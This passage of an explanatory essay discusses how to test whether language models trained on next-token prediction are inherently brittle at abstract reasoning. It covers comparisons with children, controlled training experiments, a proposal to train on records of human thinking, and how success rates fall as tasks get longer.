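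The test must also be able to detect a small gap, because a current reasoning model might lose only ten points more than children. If children's scores varied as much as in Stevenson and colleagues' study, researchers would need about 110 children for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, even with unlimited runs of the model. Using 18 puzzles per setting instead of five should reduce that number. Failing to find a gap isn't evidence of fluid abstraction unless the margin of error is small, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap they would still accept as humanlike.

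### What would bear on the "inherent" claim?

However well this test is designed, its results apply only to the models tested. To find out whether learning from tokens must make a model brittle, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect and test them all.

Researchers could train two networks with the same architecture and next-token objective, changing only the data. The first would train on ordinary text. The second would train on the same number of tokens, but with a small share of the text replaced by puzzles in thousands of invented orders and settings. If the second network handled the far puzzles as well as people do and the first did not, this would show that next-token prediction does not make brittleness unavoidable. A critic could say that the practice had merely brought the test closer to the training data, as with Lake and Baroni's grammars, so the practice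 puzzles should contain nothing like the boat and its villages.

Researchers could instead keep the data and architecture the same and change the objective, for example by training one network to fill in hidden words. If that network did much better than one trained to predict the next token, the objective would be at least partly the cause. If both failed, the data or the architecture would be the more likely cause. Researchers have already tried both kinds of change in experiments on the reversal curse, but those experiments tested the recall of facts in fairly small models.

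Mineault and colleagues expect data to matter most. They think models' abilities are uneven because text records what people did but leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They propose keeping today's architecture and training methods but adding records of that thinking, such as eye movements, brain activity and what people say as they think aloud while working on a problem. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of such data before deciding whether to expand, and they accept that nobody yet knows whether it would work. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the models had lacked the right data.

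One of their own measurements gives a mixed picture. If a model ran the same risk of failure at every moment, as in LeCun's formula, its success rate would fall from 80% to 50% when tasks became about three times as long. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fitted this pattern. For the same fall, tasks have to become about five times as long for models from GPT-4 onwards, and about 25 times as long for people. Mineault and colleagues suspect that the more extensive later training introduced with GPT-4 caused the improvement. Since then, the length of task that the best models complete with 50% success, measured by how long a person would take, has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the factor of five has hardly changed. The measurement can't show whether this limit is inherent, even though it has persisted through so much progress, because all these models had broadly similar training and a different kind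 of data or objective might change it.
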